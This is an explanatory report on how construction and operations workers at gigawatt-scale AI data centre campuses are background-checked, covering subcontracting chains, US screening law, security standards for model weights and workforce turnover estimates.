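# Background Vetting of Construction and Operations Workers at AI Megasites

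## Who builds and runs an AI megasite, and what harm could one of them do?

An AI megasite is a data centre campus for artificial intelligence that draws about a gigawatt of electrical power or more, or will when finished. A gigawatt is roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor. The campus has long halls of servers, and the substations, generators, pumps and chillers that keep them running. Companies use it to train large AI models and run them for customers. Thousands of tradespeople, most of them employed by subcontractors, build the site over several years, and a much smaller permanent staff then operates it. Somebody has to decide which of these workers to admit, to which parts of the site, and on what evidence.

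The simplest evidence of whether to trust a worker is a background check, a one-time search of records such as identity, criminal convictions and past jobs. Vetting is the whole process of deciding whether to trust a person with access, including the checks, the judgement of their results, and any monitoring afterwards. A person who passes may receive unescorted access, which is permission to enter a controlled area unaccompanied. Someone who has not passed can still work there with an escort, a vetted person who keeps the worker under direct observation.

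Vetting is meant to guard against insiders. In *People risks for users*, Britain's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), the government body that advises on physical and personnel security, defines an insider as someone who exploits, or intends to exploit, legitimate access for unauthorised purposes. Its examples include part-time employees, contractors, suppliers and customers. A guard at a gate cannot apply this definition, because intentions aren't visible. A more useful definition covers anyone with authorised access who could misuse it, including a contractor's workers. US official definitions, collected in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) in order to extend them to AI models, add that the harm may come "wittingly or unwittingly". They therefore cover an electrician who miswires a panel at the end of a long shift as well as a spy, though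 a search of criminal records is unlikely to identify workers who will make such mistakes.

### From earthworks to operation

Construction starts with machine operators, who level the ground and dig trenches for drains, cable ducts and pipes. Concrete crews and ironworkers then put up the building shell. Until the shell is up, the job differs from building a very large warehouse mainly in size, and there is little on site to steal besides fuel, tools and metal.

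Next, electricians install the transformers, switchgear, batteries and backup generators and run cable to every row of the hall, while pipefitters and ventilation specialists build the cooling plant. Amazon's announcement of an investment in Indiana also lists fibre-optic technicians, who lay the network lines. The plumbers' and pipefitters' union has members on more than 90% of US data centre projects, according to its own internal survey (Levy, *Unionized workers form alliance with rich tech giants on AI data centers*, 2026).

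Installation crews then bring in the server racks and connect them to power, coolant and the network. This sharply increases the building's value, because the chips cost more than the building itself. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* estimates the capital cost of one operating Amazon campus at $39.3 billion.

Engineers test a hall before it goes into service, a phase called commissioning. They switch on the power, put the systems under load, and deliberately cut supplies to see whether the backups take over. This work puts people in direct contact with equipment that is live or may become live. McNamara and Daalder (2026), in *Electrocutions, Intimidation and Wage Theft Haunt Europe's Data Center Workers*, describe a Romanian electrical tester at a Google campus in Saint-Ghislain, Belgium. One day in March, the tester had already worked almost ten hours when a manager asked for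 two more tests. The tester did not fetch a protective suit from a locked equipment room because doing so would have taken another 15 minutes and people were waiting.

The finished campus needs different people. *How many jobs do data centers create?* (Skinner, 2026) lists network operators, cybersecurity staff, maintenance workers and security officers. Some come from outside the industry. When Amazon celebrated 58 graduates of a one-year training programme at New Carlisle, Indiana, one of the two graduates it offered for interview had been a personal trainer (WVPE, *Amazon touts jobs as public continues to sour on data centers*, 2026).

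Construction and operation overlap, and for security the overlap matters more than the order. New Carlisle is already running, with an estimated 1,037 megawatts of power for its computers, and Epoch AI projects 1,925 megawatts in early 2028, so builders and operators share the campus in the meantime. Amazon's advertisement for a construction manager there covers commissioning, integrated system testing and support for the operation of installed facilities. In Louisiana, Meta doesn't expect to have its full permanent staff until 2036, according to the radio station KPEL 96.5. A security plan with light checks during construction and strict ones during operation would be poorly suited to the years when both happen at once.

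### How many people

Oracle's campus in Abilene, Texas, has had up to 9,000 workers on site at once, according to *Facts About Construction Safety in Abilene* (Souders, 2026). Workers there had put in nearly 20 million hours by June 2026, or about 10,000 years of full-time work at 2,000 hours a year. Because workers leave and others replace them, the total number who have worked there is higher than the peak. An example campus with the same peak might admit 36,000 different people over the whole build.

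Meta's campus in Richland Parish, Louisiana, has more power capacity but a lower forecast peak workforce. The state agency Louisiana Economic Development expects 7,500 construction jobs there (*Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project*). The table compares these two campuses with three others.

| Campus | Construction workers at peak | Permanent staff | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
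| Abilene, Texas (Oracle) | up to 9,000 so far | – | Souders |
| Richland Parish, Louisiana (Meta, 5 GW) | 7,500 forecast | about 1,000 forecast | Louisiana Economic Development |
| Pecos, Texas (Microsoft, 2 GW) | over 6,000 forecast | "hundreds" forecast | Skinner |
| El Paso, Texas (Meta) | over 4,000 forecast | over 300 forecast | Skinner |
| New Carlisle, Indiana (Amazon, 1 GW and growing) | – | about 1,000 hired by June 2026 | WVPE |

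Only the figures for Abilene and New Carlisle count people who have worked on site. The rest are forecasts by companies and governments with a project to promote, and outsiders have few ways to check them. In August 2026, Louisiana's Public Service Commission rejected a judge's recommendation that Meta provide its job and electricity figures, as Mahoney reported in *Meta's Data Center Will Be the Biggest in the U.S.* (2026).

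The ratio of builders to operators also varies. Meta's numbers imply about thirteen builders at peak for each permanent worker in El Paso, and seven or eight in Richland Parish. Amazon's announcement for its campuses in north-west Louisiana, which Skinner also cites, lists 2,250 construction jobs and 750 full-time posts, a ratio of three to one. Some of the difference may come from how each company defines a permanent job.

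### Who employs them

The company whose name is on the campus employs few of the people who build it. As owner, it pays for the project, sets the terms and hires one or more general contractors, the firms that run the whole build. *Meta commits $50B to Louisiana data center, surrounding region* (Thibault, 2026) lists three for Meta's site in Richland Parish, Turner, Mortenson and DPR. A general contractor has its own managers and some crews, but passes most of the work to subcontractors for each trade, such as electrical work or cooling. Those firms may pass parts of it to smaller firms or to staffing agencies that supply temporary workers. The firm that pays a worker's wages and keeps the personnel file can therefore be several contracts away from the owner. Souders, an Oracle executive, refers to the people building the company's data centres as "our partners' construction crews".

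The Belgian case shows how long the chain can get. Google owns the campus, and an Irish company, Dornan Engineering, was the main electrical subcontractor. The tester's supervisors were based in Estonia, and the tester, whose family was in Romania, had a week-to-week contract. One request for an extra test reached him by word of mouth through an intermediary. With an arrangement like this, an owner may know very little directly about a person handling its high-voltage equipment. McNamara and Daalder were investigating labour abuse in Europe, where firms routinely send crews across borders, so their case doesn't show how common such arrangements are in Texas or Indiana.

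American subcontracting chains have many firms as well as many tiers. Meta (2026) reports more than $1.6 billion in contracts with Louisiana businesses since the end of 2024, and the state runs an online portal where local companies can register for subcontracts. Some of these firms provide services other than construction. One is a charter bus company that has grown from 40 coaches to 102 and has drivers on the site.

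Unions also influence who works on a site. On a union job, the local union hall often refers electricians to the subcontractor that employs them. A spokesperson for the Associated General Contractors of America, a trade association, told Levy that the data centre workforce is probably about one-third union, like that of commercial construction generally. Google says union workers provide more than half of the labour on its own data centres. Unions have also negotiated labour agreements for particular campuses, including one for Oracle and OpenAI in Michigan.

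Data centres continue to rely on contractors after they open. NPSA notes that operators often have relatively few staff of their own on site and work alongside their clients' engineers and outside firms that provide security, cleaning and maintenance. Salute, a service company that works for most of the world's data centre operators, supplies security personnel from early construction through to daily operation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026). At New Carlisle, Amazon owns the chips that the AI company Anthropic uses, so Anthropic's models depend on the conduct of people hired by Amazon or one of its contractors.

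### What one of them could do

How much harm a worker could do depends on how far construction has progressed and what the worker can reach. Theft is possible from the first weeks, requires no special skill or access to live equipment, and has by far the longest public record. Blair reported in *Masked thieves hit Culpeper data center site 3 times in a month* (2026) that investigators in Culpeper County, Virginia, were looking for two masked suspects in October 2026, after three break-ins within a month cost a data centre construction site more than $200,000 in copper and tools.

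Thefts of computer hardware in transit involve larger sums. Morales (2026), in *Cargo thieves target AI data center supplies in $1.3 million heists*, reports that the authorities recovered $300,000 of copper wire and $1 million of data centre equipment at a truck stop near Chicago. *Thieves Make Off With $11.4 Million in NVIDIA Hardware* covers the theft of a single haul of chips. Wilkins (2026), in *Thieves Are Making a Fortune Heisting AI Data Center Equipment*, cites experts who put the total since June 2026 at over $100 million. Tom's Hardware's *Data center gear is being hijacked in transit* gives a higher figure of hundreds of millions and reports that some of the hardware goes to China.

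These cases are weak evidence about insiders. The hijackings took place on the road, before the goods reached anyone at a campus, and the Culpeper suspects were still unidentified. Workers may have helped with some of the thefts, since a thief benefits from knowing the deliveries or the layout, but this is only a suspicion.

Anyone on site can damage power or cooling equipment, but during construction this mostly causes expense and delay, because commissioning tests are meant to find faults before anyone depends on the hall. Causing a failure that the tests miss or the backup systems cannot absorb would require the training of an electrician, cooling engineer or controls technician, and usually access to live equipment. Anthony Ferrante, a former White House cyber official, told Bloomberg Government that people overlook the plainer technology around the servers, such as cooling, fire suppression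 and access control, and that someone who compromised it could in effect shut down all the computers. Vetting workers would not have stopped the recorded attack, in which drones hit Amazon data centres in the Middle East in March 2026 and caused temporary outages.

Hidden devices and altered equipment are a concern in the middle of construction, when ceilings and cabinets are open and many strangers have good reason to carry boxes around. Skill matters more than access to live systems, since the equipment may be switched off during the tampering and the harm comes later. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a think tank's study of campuses that train the most advanced models, treats tampering with hardware and with firmware (the software built into a device) as a threat with national security consequences. It also points out how many cards,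 switches and other components an operator has to trust. A small case from outside the industry shows the simplest form of tampering. The supervisor in Tom's Hardware's *US Customs supervisor busted for stealing Core i7 CPUs* replaced processors, memory and hard drives in Homeland Security computers with inferior parts, causing about $105,800 in damage. The stolen parts went on sale online, which suggests the motive was money. A foreign intelligence service would want to tamper more subtly, and its work would be much less likely to appear in the news.

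The most serious fear is that someone will copy the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, because whoever copies them has the model. The weights are not on a campus until its servers are in use, and being near a rack is not enough to read what it holds. Copying them takes both computing skill and access to live machines or the systems that manage them, and few people on a campus have both. The Foundation for American Innovation identifies two weak points: the management systems, where one compromise can spread across a whole cluster, and the checkpoints that operators save during training to recover from faults, since each checkpoint is a portable copy of the model. A person with the same access could instead spoil a training run.

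The public record appears to hold no case of a construction worker or a data centre technician stealing weights, but cases could be missing from it. The same study found that the industry has no common vocabulary for such events. The laws that make companies disclose security incidents cover only some of them. Surveys do not fill the gap either. In a 2026 survey by the trade association AFCOM, more than half of data centre professionals named human threats as the biggest risk to their infrastructure, but the question did not separate insiders from outsiders.

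The proven cases of people misusing authorised access to systems and secrets come from government, and Pistillo and colleagues list several. Terry Childs, San Francisco's principal network engineer, denied the city administrative control over parts of its network. Edward Snowden had access to classified information as a contractor for the National Security Agency. Harold Martin, an IT specialist at a defence contractor, kept secret material at home and in a car. All three had jobs closer to running a campus than to building one, and two worked for contractors.

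## How are these workers screened today, and what requires it?

No federal rule in the United States requires people with access to AI data centres to undergo background checks or hold a security clearance, which is a government decision that a person is eligible to see classified information. *Securing the Stack* (2026), a study of threats to these sites by the think tank American Security Project, attributes this gap to how the government classifies infrastructure. The government recognises 16 critical sectors and assigns each to a federal agency that can set minimum security requirements. Data centres are not a sector of their own, so no single agency is responsible for setting theirs.

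Most of the pressure to screen workers comes from site owners. Bloomberg Government reported in April 2026 that data centre owners, many of them technology giants, largely dictate the physical protection of their sites. An owner writes its screening requirements into the contract with the general contractor, which passes them on to subcontractors. These contracts are usually private, and one owner may require much more than another, but the commercial screening process they rely on is much the same across American construction.

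### An electrician, from hiring to badge

Suppose a union hall refers an electrician to a subcontractor on a campus in Texas. The general contractor first checked the subcontractor months earlier, before accepting its bid. This check, known as prequalification, usually covers a firm's safety record, insurance, finances and past projects, and may include asking how the firm screens its workers. It can keep out a careless company, but it doesn't cover the electrician, whom the subcontractor may not have met at that point.

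The subcontractor must then tell the electrician, in a separate document, that it wants a background report from an outside firm, and get written permission. The Fair Credit Reporting Act, the federal law on such reports, requires both steps. An electrician who refuses can expect to lose the job.

A screening company can use a worker's name, date of birth and Social Security number to run an identity trace. The trace searches commercial records, largely from credit bureaus, for other names and past addresses linked to the number. The company uses the results mainly to decide which courts' records to search. The trace alone cannot prove that the number belongs to the person who supplied it.

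The screening company searches for criminal records in the counties where the electrician has lived, because the United States has no single public register of convictions and most criminal cases begin and end in a county or other local court. It often also searches a private "national" database assembled from courts, prisons and sex offender registers. The database's coverage varies by state and its entries go out of date, so a careful company checks any match against the original court file.

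A search limited to county records would miss federal convictions, because federal courts keep separate records. This hardly matters for a warehouse, but it matters more for an AI site because prosecutors usually bring espionage, export control and major trade secret cases in federal court. The ordinary process also leaves out the FBI's fingerprint files. Private employers can generally use those only where a law provides for it, and there appears to be no such law for data centre construction.

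How far back the report goes depends on the type of record. The Fair Credit Reporting Act generally bars screening companies from reporting arrests that did not lead to a conviction after seven years, but this limit does not apply to jobs that pay $75,000 a year or more. Federal law sets no time limit for reporting convictions, though some states do, and many employers ask for only seven years of records.

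Drug tests and medical checks usually happen at the same time. Verified Credentials' *What to Know About Contractor Background Checks for Data Center Construction*, a guide from a screening company, says site managers often judge workers on criminal history, physical fitness and a test for controlled substances. The last two are meant to prevent accidents more than espionage or theft, which is reasonable because construction accounts for about a fifth of workplace deaths in the United States. Much of what the industry calls screening was therefore not designed to address insider threats.

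The company, which sells the screening, says it usually takes one to three days per candidate. That is plausible for a person with few past addresses in counties that keep their records online. Elsewhere, a court clerk may have to look up the file by hand, which takes longer. Three days is enough to search records but leaves little time to interview a former foreman or ask why someone left a job.

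The number of workers also pushes projects towards standardized screening. If the example campus takes three years to build, with 250 working days a year, screening its 36,000 workers means opening an average of 48 new files every working day. Verified Credentials advises large projects to apply one standard policy to all subcontractors, manage it through a central system and have firms submit names early. Such a process can be fair and quick, but it leaves little room for judgement about individuals.

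Federal law does require a separate check of the right to work. The employer examines identity and work documents and completes Form I-9 within three business days of the first day of work. Some states also make employers compare the details with federal records through E-Verify, an online system. The check has known limits, and it covers permission to work rather than trustworthiness. The firm that hires the electrician is responsible for it, and that firm may be a staffing agency, so the owner may never see the documents. Because the legal deadline falls after work has begun, an owner that wants the result before the electrician enters the site has to put that in the contract.

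The screening company reports what it found, the subcontractor then decides whether to employ the electrician, and the owner or general contractor decides whether to issue a badge. Before rejecting someone because of the report, an employer must give that person a copy. Employment law also restricts the grounds for rejection. Depending on the contract, the subcontractor may pay for the checks and include the cost in its bid, or the owner may pay a screening company directly.

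The owner may learn very little about what the checks found. Verified Credentials recommends that companies keep screening documents with access logs, ready for an audit, but says a contractor's endorsement can sometimes replace records that are unavailable. This endorsement is the employer's word that its worker is acceptable, and the owner may have no contract with that employer.

The last step is the site induction, a briefing on hazards, emergency procedures and site rules. The electrician then receives a physical or digital badge, which a guard or turnstile can check to confirm that the worker is approved. A worker who stays for two years may never be checked again unless the contract requires it.

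### People hired for the running site

A technician hired to maintain servers goes through many of the same steps, often with a closer look at education and past employment. But the technician has access to live equipment, and may have it for years.

The large cloud companies describe their screening to customers in general terms. Google has told customers that it verifies education and previous employment before hiring, and that it may add criminal, credit and immigration checks where local law allows, depending on the position. Oracle has said that it uses an outside agency to screen new employees in the United States. Microsoft has gone further by repeating background checks every two years for staff in its cloud services.

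Amazon Web Services has described a system in which employees who need to enter a data center must request access and give a business reason. Approval covers only the parts of the building they need, for a limited time, and visitors are escorted. Under such a system, an employee who has passed a background check still needs separate approval to enter a server hall.

Companies write these descriptions for cloud customers, and mostly cover their own employees in finished data centres. The descriptions are weaker evidence about contractors' staff, and weaker still about a campus where builders work next to an operating data hall. They also rarely list the offences that would disqualify an applicant or give the number of people who fail, so an outsider cannot tell how strict the checks are.

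Many states license security guards individually. Texas, for example, takes guards' fingerprints and searches criminal history records before it registers them. A contract guard at a Texas campus may therefore have passed a government records check that the electricians and server technicians there have not. The licence is meant to protect the public from unsuitable guards, and the state also requires it for guards at shopping centres.

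Checks at hiring become less informative as people's circumstances and attitudes change, so Britain's guidance for data centre owners, NPSA's *People risks for owners* (2023), recommends a programme of monitoring and review. In such a programme, line managers watch for problems and talk to their staff, the organisation regularly reviews people's vetting, and security teams check computer logs for unusual behaviour. Workers also need a confidential way to report concerns about anyone on site, including managers and visitors.

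Warning signs are easier to spot among an operator's own staff. Guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes personnel files as especially important because lasting disgruntlement or conflict with colleagues often precedes some types of insider crime. On an AI megasite, the operator has the access logs, but a subcontractor usually knows about conflicts among its workers. Neither has both kinds of information unless they share it, which raises privacy problems.

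### What customers and auditors ask for

These requirements come from customers as well as owners. Business customers often ask a data centre operator for proof that it meets a recognised security standard, and most such standards cover personnel.

ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, calls for background checks on candidates before they join and continuing checks afterward, in proportion to the risk and to the sensitivity of the information they will handle. In a SOC 2 report, an independent auditor examines whether the controls a service company has designed for itself meet general criteria and whether staff follow them. If the company has promised to screen every new employee, the auditor can ask for the paperwork for a sample of them. This shows that the checks took place but reveals little about how thorough they were.

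An organisation that applies SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls, assigns a level of risk to every position and sets screening criteria for each. It screens people before giving them access to a system, has them sign access agreements, and screens them again at intervals it chooses. An optional control restricts unescorted access to the building that houses the system. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026) reproduces several of the catalogue's controls as the basis for a stricter draft standard.

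Other parts of the catalogue cover outside firms. One requires the organisation to set personnel security requirements for external providers and monitor whether they comply. Another, on supply chains, requires that the controls in a main contractor's contract also appear in its subcontractors' contracts. In principle, an owner can therefore apply a screening rule to every tier of a project.

SP 800-53 protects information systems, and an electrician who pulls cable through an empty hall has no access to one because the hall doesn't have one yet. The screening control starts to apply when servers arrive or when the hall connects to a network that is already running. By then the electrician may have spent a year working inside the walls and ceilings. An owner can choose to apply the controls earlier, but SP 800-53 does not require this.

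Whether the catalogue binds a company depends on its customers. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), by lawyers at Wiley Rein, notes that contractors must implement it under federal procurement rules and FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for government use. The American Security Project notes that federal AI systems in commercial clouds must meet FedRAMP's physical security requirements, some of which are meant to deter insiders. A campus that only trains a private company's models can remain outside the programme.

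The Foundation for American Innovation tested these and other standards against the case of a data centre with one owner and one tenant that trains frontier models. It concluded that the most widely used standards work well in their intended settings but were not written for such a site. AI companies and operators therefore either treat a training site like an ordinary data centre or improvise their own controls. As a stopgap, the foundation recommends starting from the strictest baseline of SP 800-53 and documenting where an AI training cluster needs something different. It stresses technical gaps, such as network traffic that conventional inspection tools cannot handle. Existing personnel controls, by contrast, could apply to an AI site almost unchanged if somebody decided which workers they cover.

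British guidance from the NPSA recommends the same personnel security measures for contractors as for direct employees. Where this is impossible, the organisation should assess the risk of a lower standard and look for alternative measures. Everyone, including temporary workers, should be screened at a level that matches their role, including checks on identity and right to work. People who change jobs within the organisation may need new checks. The guidance is advisory, covers data centres in general, and dates from early 2023, before anyone was building at today's scale. Even so, it would give an owner little justification for checking its own technicians while relying on subcontractors' assurances about everyone else.

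The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI bases background checks on access to the model rather than to the building. Developers of the most capable models sign the code voluntarily. Its security chapter commits them to checking employees and contractors who have, or could reasonably gain, access to unreleased model weights, as well as people who can reach the systems that control that access. The checks would cover a contractor's technician with administrator rights, but almost certainly not someone who installs electrical transformers.

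### The missing American standard

The federal government has started to write security guidance for AI data centres. America's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for new technical standards for high-security sites, and a year later NIST published a first draft of a related document, SP 800-239. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), as the draft is titled, calls insider threats a critical risk and names employees, contractors and administrators as possible sources. It also acknowledges a lack of established standards for AI data centre security.

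Their draft will not fill the gap for site workers because it covers only the computing environment: how people and programs gain access to the machines, manage them, run jobs and store data. Guo and Tomlinson leave the site perimeter, the building, the power and cooling controls, the supply chain and personnel to what they call "a correlative initiative". The remedies they recommend for insiders are therefore technical: verifying every user and device continuously, logging activity, and requiring human approval for critical actions such as putting a model into service.

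That other initiative seems to have published nothing by early December 2026, but there are signs of work on it. NIST's *Securing AI Data Center* (2026), the announcement of a two-day online workshop in July, listed facility construction and physical and personnel security among the topics. The workshop agenda (NIST, 2026) included a discussion session on those subjects, led by staff of the defence department's supercomputing programme. Tomlinson, of NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also gave a talk titled "AI Data Center Security Standard Framework". This framework may well be the initiative that the draft mentions, but the agenda gives only the talk's title.

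Even a voluntary standard could affect who gets a badge. Wiley Rein's lawyers note that the final version of SP 800-239 may end up in procurement rules and contracts, as earlier NIST publications did. A document on personnel could do the same if an owner adopted it to satisfy a government customer and then wrote it into the contract for the next building. NIST took comments on its draft until 25 September 2026, so the final text may still be some way off, and construction is continuing in the meantime.

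Industry guidance is also at an early stage. *Data Center Security Principles* (2026), from the Security Industry Association, a trade body for security companies, lists twelve principles, and none mentions background checks. The closest three are to give people only the minimum access they need, trust nobody by default, and match protection to a formal risk assessment. A site could follow all three without checking its workers' pasts, because they concern what a person can reach. The association plans more detailed best practices.

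Other federal action has been voluntary so far. In April 2026, Bloomberg Government reported no sign that the administration wanted security requirements specific to data centres. The White House accord with leading AI companies followed in September. Its minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by the end of January 2027, so it is too early to know whether they will cover the people who build or maintain the sites.

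### Security levels for model weights

The most detailed proposals come from people concerned about the theft of AI models. *Securing AI Model Weights*, from the security company Irregular, summarises an influential study that its chief executive wrote with the research organisation RAND. The study describes 38 ways to attack a model's weights and defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, for increasingly capable attackers. *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, describes SL1 as a defence against amateurs, SL3 against insiders or more advanced criminal groups, and SL5 against a state pursuing a priority target. The speaker guessed that most leading AI companies were between completing SL2 and reaching SL3, which would mean that many were still working towards the level at which insiders become a central concern. The guess rests on no public data, and companies may have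 progressed since.

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* extends the approach to the research ideas behind the models. Its higher levels combine more isolated facilities with more intensive personnel measures. Each organisation decides which of its ideas deserve that protection.

Thiergart and colleagues have drafted requirements for SL5, the top level. They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. They thank the security chiefs of OpenAI and Fluidstack, a data centre company, among others, for contributions, though this does not mean those people endorse the text. The first draft, from March 2026, gives every position one of five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5. It requires people at every level to complete a long disclosure form modelled on the government's form for security clearances.

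| Level | Vetting beyond the disclosure form | What the person agrees to |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 | New screening every 18 months | Confidentiality and monitoring |
| SenL-2 | Periodic criminal checks and account audits, as at SenL-1 | The same |
| SenL-3 | More monitoring than at SenL-2 | Also to report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Interviews with the person and with references | Also to give notice of travel and accept two-person approval of critical actions |
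| SenL-5 | Interviews, intensive monitoring and new screening every 13 months | Also to follow special rules for custodians of the weights and accept restrictions after leaving |

The strictest rule covers entry to the areas that hold protected systems. Only people at SenL-5 may enter without an escort, and at least two authorised people must be present at all times. Everyone else, including vendors' engineers and colleagues at SenL-4, needs a SenL-5 holder with them throughout the visit, and the site logs everything they do. This is demanding but conceivable in a server hall with a few visitors a day, though it would be very hard to maintain in one where crews are still installing racks.

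No law or contract requires companies to adopt the draft, and the task force expects to revise it considerably. The draft is far more demanding than the electrician's one-to-three-day screening, but the task force still doubts that it is enough. The draft describes its five levels as the closest that private companies can feasibly come to government clearances, and says private vetting is inherently limited because companies can use only sources that are lawfully open to them. It says AI companies may need the government's help, through classified contracts, shared information or new legal powers, to withstand a foreign intelligence service.

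## What do subcontracting, turnover and temporary or migrant labour do to screening?

Commercial screening works best for people with one employer, a settled address and a long stay in the job. Many workers on an AI megasite have none of these. A staffing agency may employ them for six weeks, while they rent a room two states from home and report to a foreman they met that morning, so their background checks are less informative. Turnover also means that the site needs far more checks than it has jobs, because each replacement worker must be checked.

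### What reaches the owner

Suppose the electrician in Texas gets the job through a staffing agency instead of a union hall. The agency is the legal employer, so it usually orders and receives the background report. The report lists an eight-year-old theft conviction and a second court file that the clerk could not find. The agency decides that neither matters and tells the electrical subcontractor that the electrician has passed. The subcontractor adds the electrician to a list of cleared workers. The general contractor's badge office then enters "approved" in its system, and the owner may never see more than that entry.

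When a worker's record is reduced to one word as it passes through four companies, little is lost if the record is clean, but the details needed to judge a borderline case disappear. The agency has already judged those details, and it is paid only if the electrician starts work, which gives it a reason to approve borderline cases. Even a conscientious agency may judge an old theft conviction as it would for a warehouse job if nobody has told it what the data hall will contain.

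The firms have reasons to pass on so little. The Fair Credit Reporting Act limits the purposes for which a company may obtain a report, and the reports contain private information. If a general contractor decides whether to accept individual agency workers, a court may also treat it as their joint employer and hold it liable for wages and discrimination claims. An owner can avoid many of these problems by writing the disqualifying criteria itself and having the screening company report directly whether each worker meets them.

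Some screening problems begin before anyone has named a worker. In *Manage fraud risks in data center construction*, the accounting and consulting firm Grant Thornton warns that owners in a hurry shorten prequalification and postpone reviews of who ultimately owns a contractor. It also lists shell companies and worker misclassification, in which a firm treats its employees as independent contractors. Grant Thornton is writing about fraud, which it sells services to combat, but hidden ownership and misclassification also affect vetting. An owner that doesn't know who controls a subcontractor has little basis for trusting its assurances. A misclassified worker may have no employer that runs checks, since companies do not complete Form I-9 for independent contractors.

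EDF, the owner of Hinkley Point C, a nuclear plant under construction in Somerset, England, chose a more central arrangement, which keeps the results together but makes every contractor wait when it is slow. *Contractors fuming over Hinkley security delays* (Prior, 2018) reported that independent agencies checked the workers and the security company G4S administered the process under an £80 million contract with EDF. Workers waited more than six weeks for clearance, and one site source said that many heard about the delays and took other jobs. EDF responded with a new level of access, which some groups could get within 24 hours. Rullion, a screening company that EDF has approved, now advertises checks for the site in under eight days.

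### When a crew leaves or a worker moves

A general contractor may have to replace an entire crew at short notice. Grant Thornton describes a project on which a critical subcontractor became insolvent, causing substantial delays and extra cost. If this happened to the electrical subcontractor on a campus, another firm might offer 200 electricians for Monday morning. Even if each check took only one to three days, somebody would have to collect forms and written permission from all 200, and the last of them could not start until the slowest county court responded. The general contractor could leave the hall idle, pay vetted people to escort the newcomers, or accept the new firm's word that it had already screened them, which would cost nothing that day.

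After a crew leaves, its badges still open the gate until somebody cancels them, and the owner may not know who has left. *Solving the 9 Core Workforce Challenges Data Center Construction*, a guide from Field Control Analytics, which sells badge systems, lists outdated badge records among the problems. The guide also notes that work often begins before a permanent fence is up, so a site may have no reliable record of who was there in the early days.

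An electrician who moves from a campus in Texas to one in Louisiana will usually need a new check, because the first report went to a different employer. American data centre construction appears to have no shared register of cleared workers. Repeating the check costs money, but the loss of information is more serious. If a foreman in Texas removed the electrician for repeatedly entering a restricted room, court records would not show it. The old employer may confirm only a job title and dates, for fear of a lawsuit, so the Louisiana check may miss the removal.

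*Pre-employment screening and national security vetting*, the Office for Nuclear Regulation's guidance to its inspectors, includes arrangements for adverse notifications, which give British nuclear sites a formal way to report concerns about workers. Any equivalent for American data centres would need safeguards, because a false or spiteful entry could bar a worker from every campus in the country.

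Workers also change employers without leaving the campus. Field Control Analytics recommends a system that can link one worker's profile to several companies. The badge office could then see the change, and the earlier check might still count. Without such a link, the same person can appear as two workers and be checked twice.

### How many people pass through

The number of people to vet is the starting crew plus every later arrival, whether that person replaces someone or fills a new post. Take the simplest case, a crew of constant size *W*. If a share *s* of the crew leaves each month and new people replace them, the total after *T* months is:

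*N* = *W* + (*W* × *s* × *T*)

A national average gives a first value for *s*. An average of 4.0% of US construction workers left their employer each month in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Annual average total separations rates by industry and region, not seasonally adjusted*. At that rate, a crew of 9,000 would need 360 replacements a month, or 12,960 over three years, for a total of about 22,000 people including the original crew.

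This figure may well be too low for a campus, because the survey counts only people who leave an employer. An electrician whose subcontractor sends them to another project leaves the campus but not the employer. Whole trades also move on when their phase ends. On the other hand, a real campus has its peak workforce for only part of the build, and some people who leave come back.

Counts from actual projects include all of these movements. Sitemetric, a company that tracks site workers, reports on its page *Data Center Construction* that unnamed "campus-scale projects" have more than 4,000 people on site daily and more than 16,000 registered, a ratio of about four. Applying that ratio to the example campus's peak of 9,000 gives its 36,000 different people. That figure is an assumption based on one vendor's numbers. Some registered workers may never have turned up, and daily attendance is usually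 below the peak, so the ratio of registered workers to peak workforce could be lower than four.

The best official figures come from the London 2012 Olympics. According to the Olympic Delivery Authority's *Setting new standards for construction*, more than 46,000 people worked on the Olympic Park and Village during the main construction, with a peak of more than 12,000 at one time. The total was about 3.8 times the peak, which is close to the vendor's ratio, although stadiums and flats need a different mix of trades from a data centre.

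Other large projects give a much wider range. CHIPS for America's *TSMC Arizona Community Impact Report* (2024) forecasts more than 20,000 "unique accumulated construction jobs" over five years at a chip plant in Phoenix. In an earlier statement quoted by Wccftech, the company said 12,000 people worked on the site each day. Crossrail, the railway under London, is at the other extreme. Its chief executive said 75,000 people had worked on the wider project, according to Full Fact's *How many jobs has Crossrail created?* (2022), while Crossrail Learning Legacy's *Talent and Resources* gives a peak of over 10,000.

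| Project | People at one time | Total | Ratio | Total for a peak of 9,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre projects (Sitemetric) | 4,000+ daily | 16,000+ registered | 4.0 | 36,000 |
| Olympic Park and Village (Olympic Delivery Authority) | 12,000+ at peak | 46,000+ employed | 3.8 | 34,500 |
| TSMC Arizona (Wccftech, CHIPS for America) | 12,000 daily | 20,000+ jobs forecast | 1.7 | 15,000 |
| Crossrail (Crossrail Learning Legacy, Full Fact) | 10,000+ at peak | 75,000 on the wider project | 7.5 | 67,500 |

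The TSMC and Crossrail ratios deserve little weight. TSMC's relies on a forecast of jobs rather than a count of people, and Crossrail's figure for the "wider project" may include many people who never entered a construction site.

Published figures for two nuclear projects close in size to the example campus are mostly headcounts at one moment. Georgia Power says over 9,000 construction workers were on site at the peak of its Vogtle expansion. Construction Briefing's *UK’s Hinkley Point C hits peak construction with 26,000 workers involved* reports about 12,000 people on site at Hinkley Point C. The headline's 26,000 includes people working elsewhere in Britain, so dividing it by 12,000 would not measure turnover.

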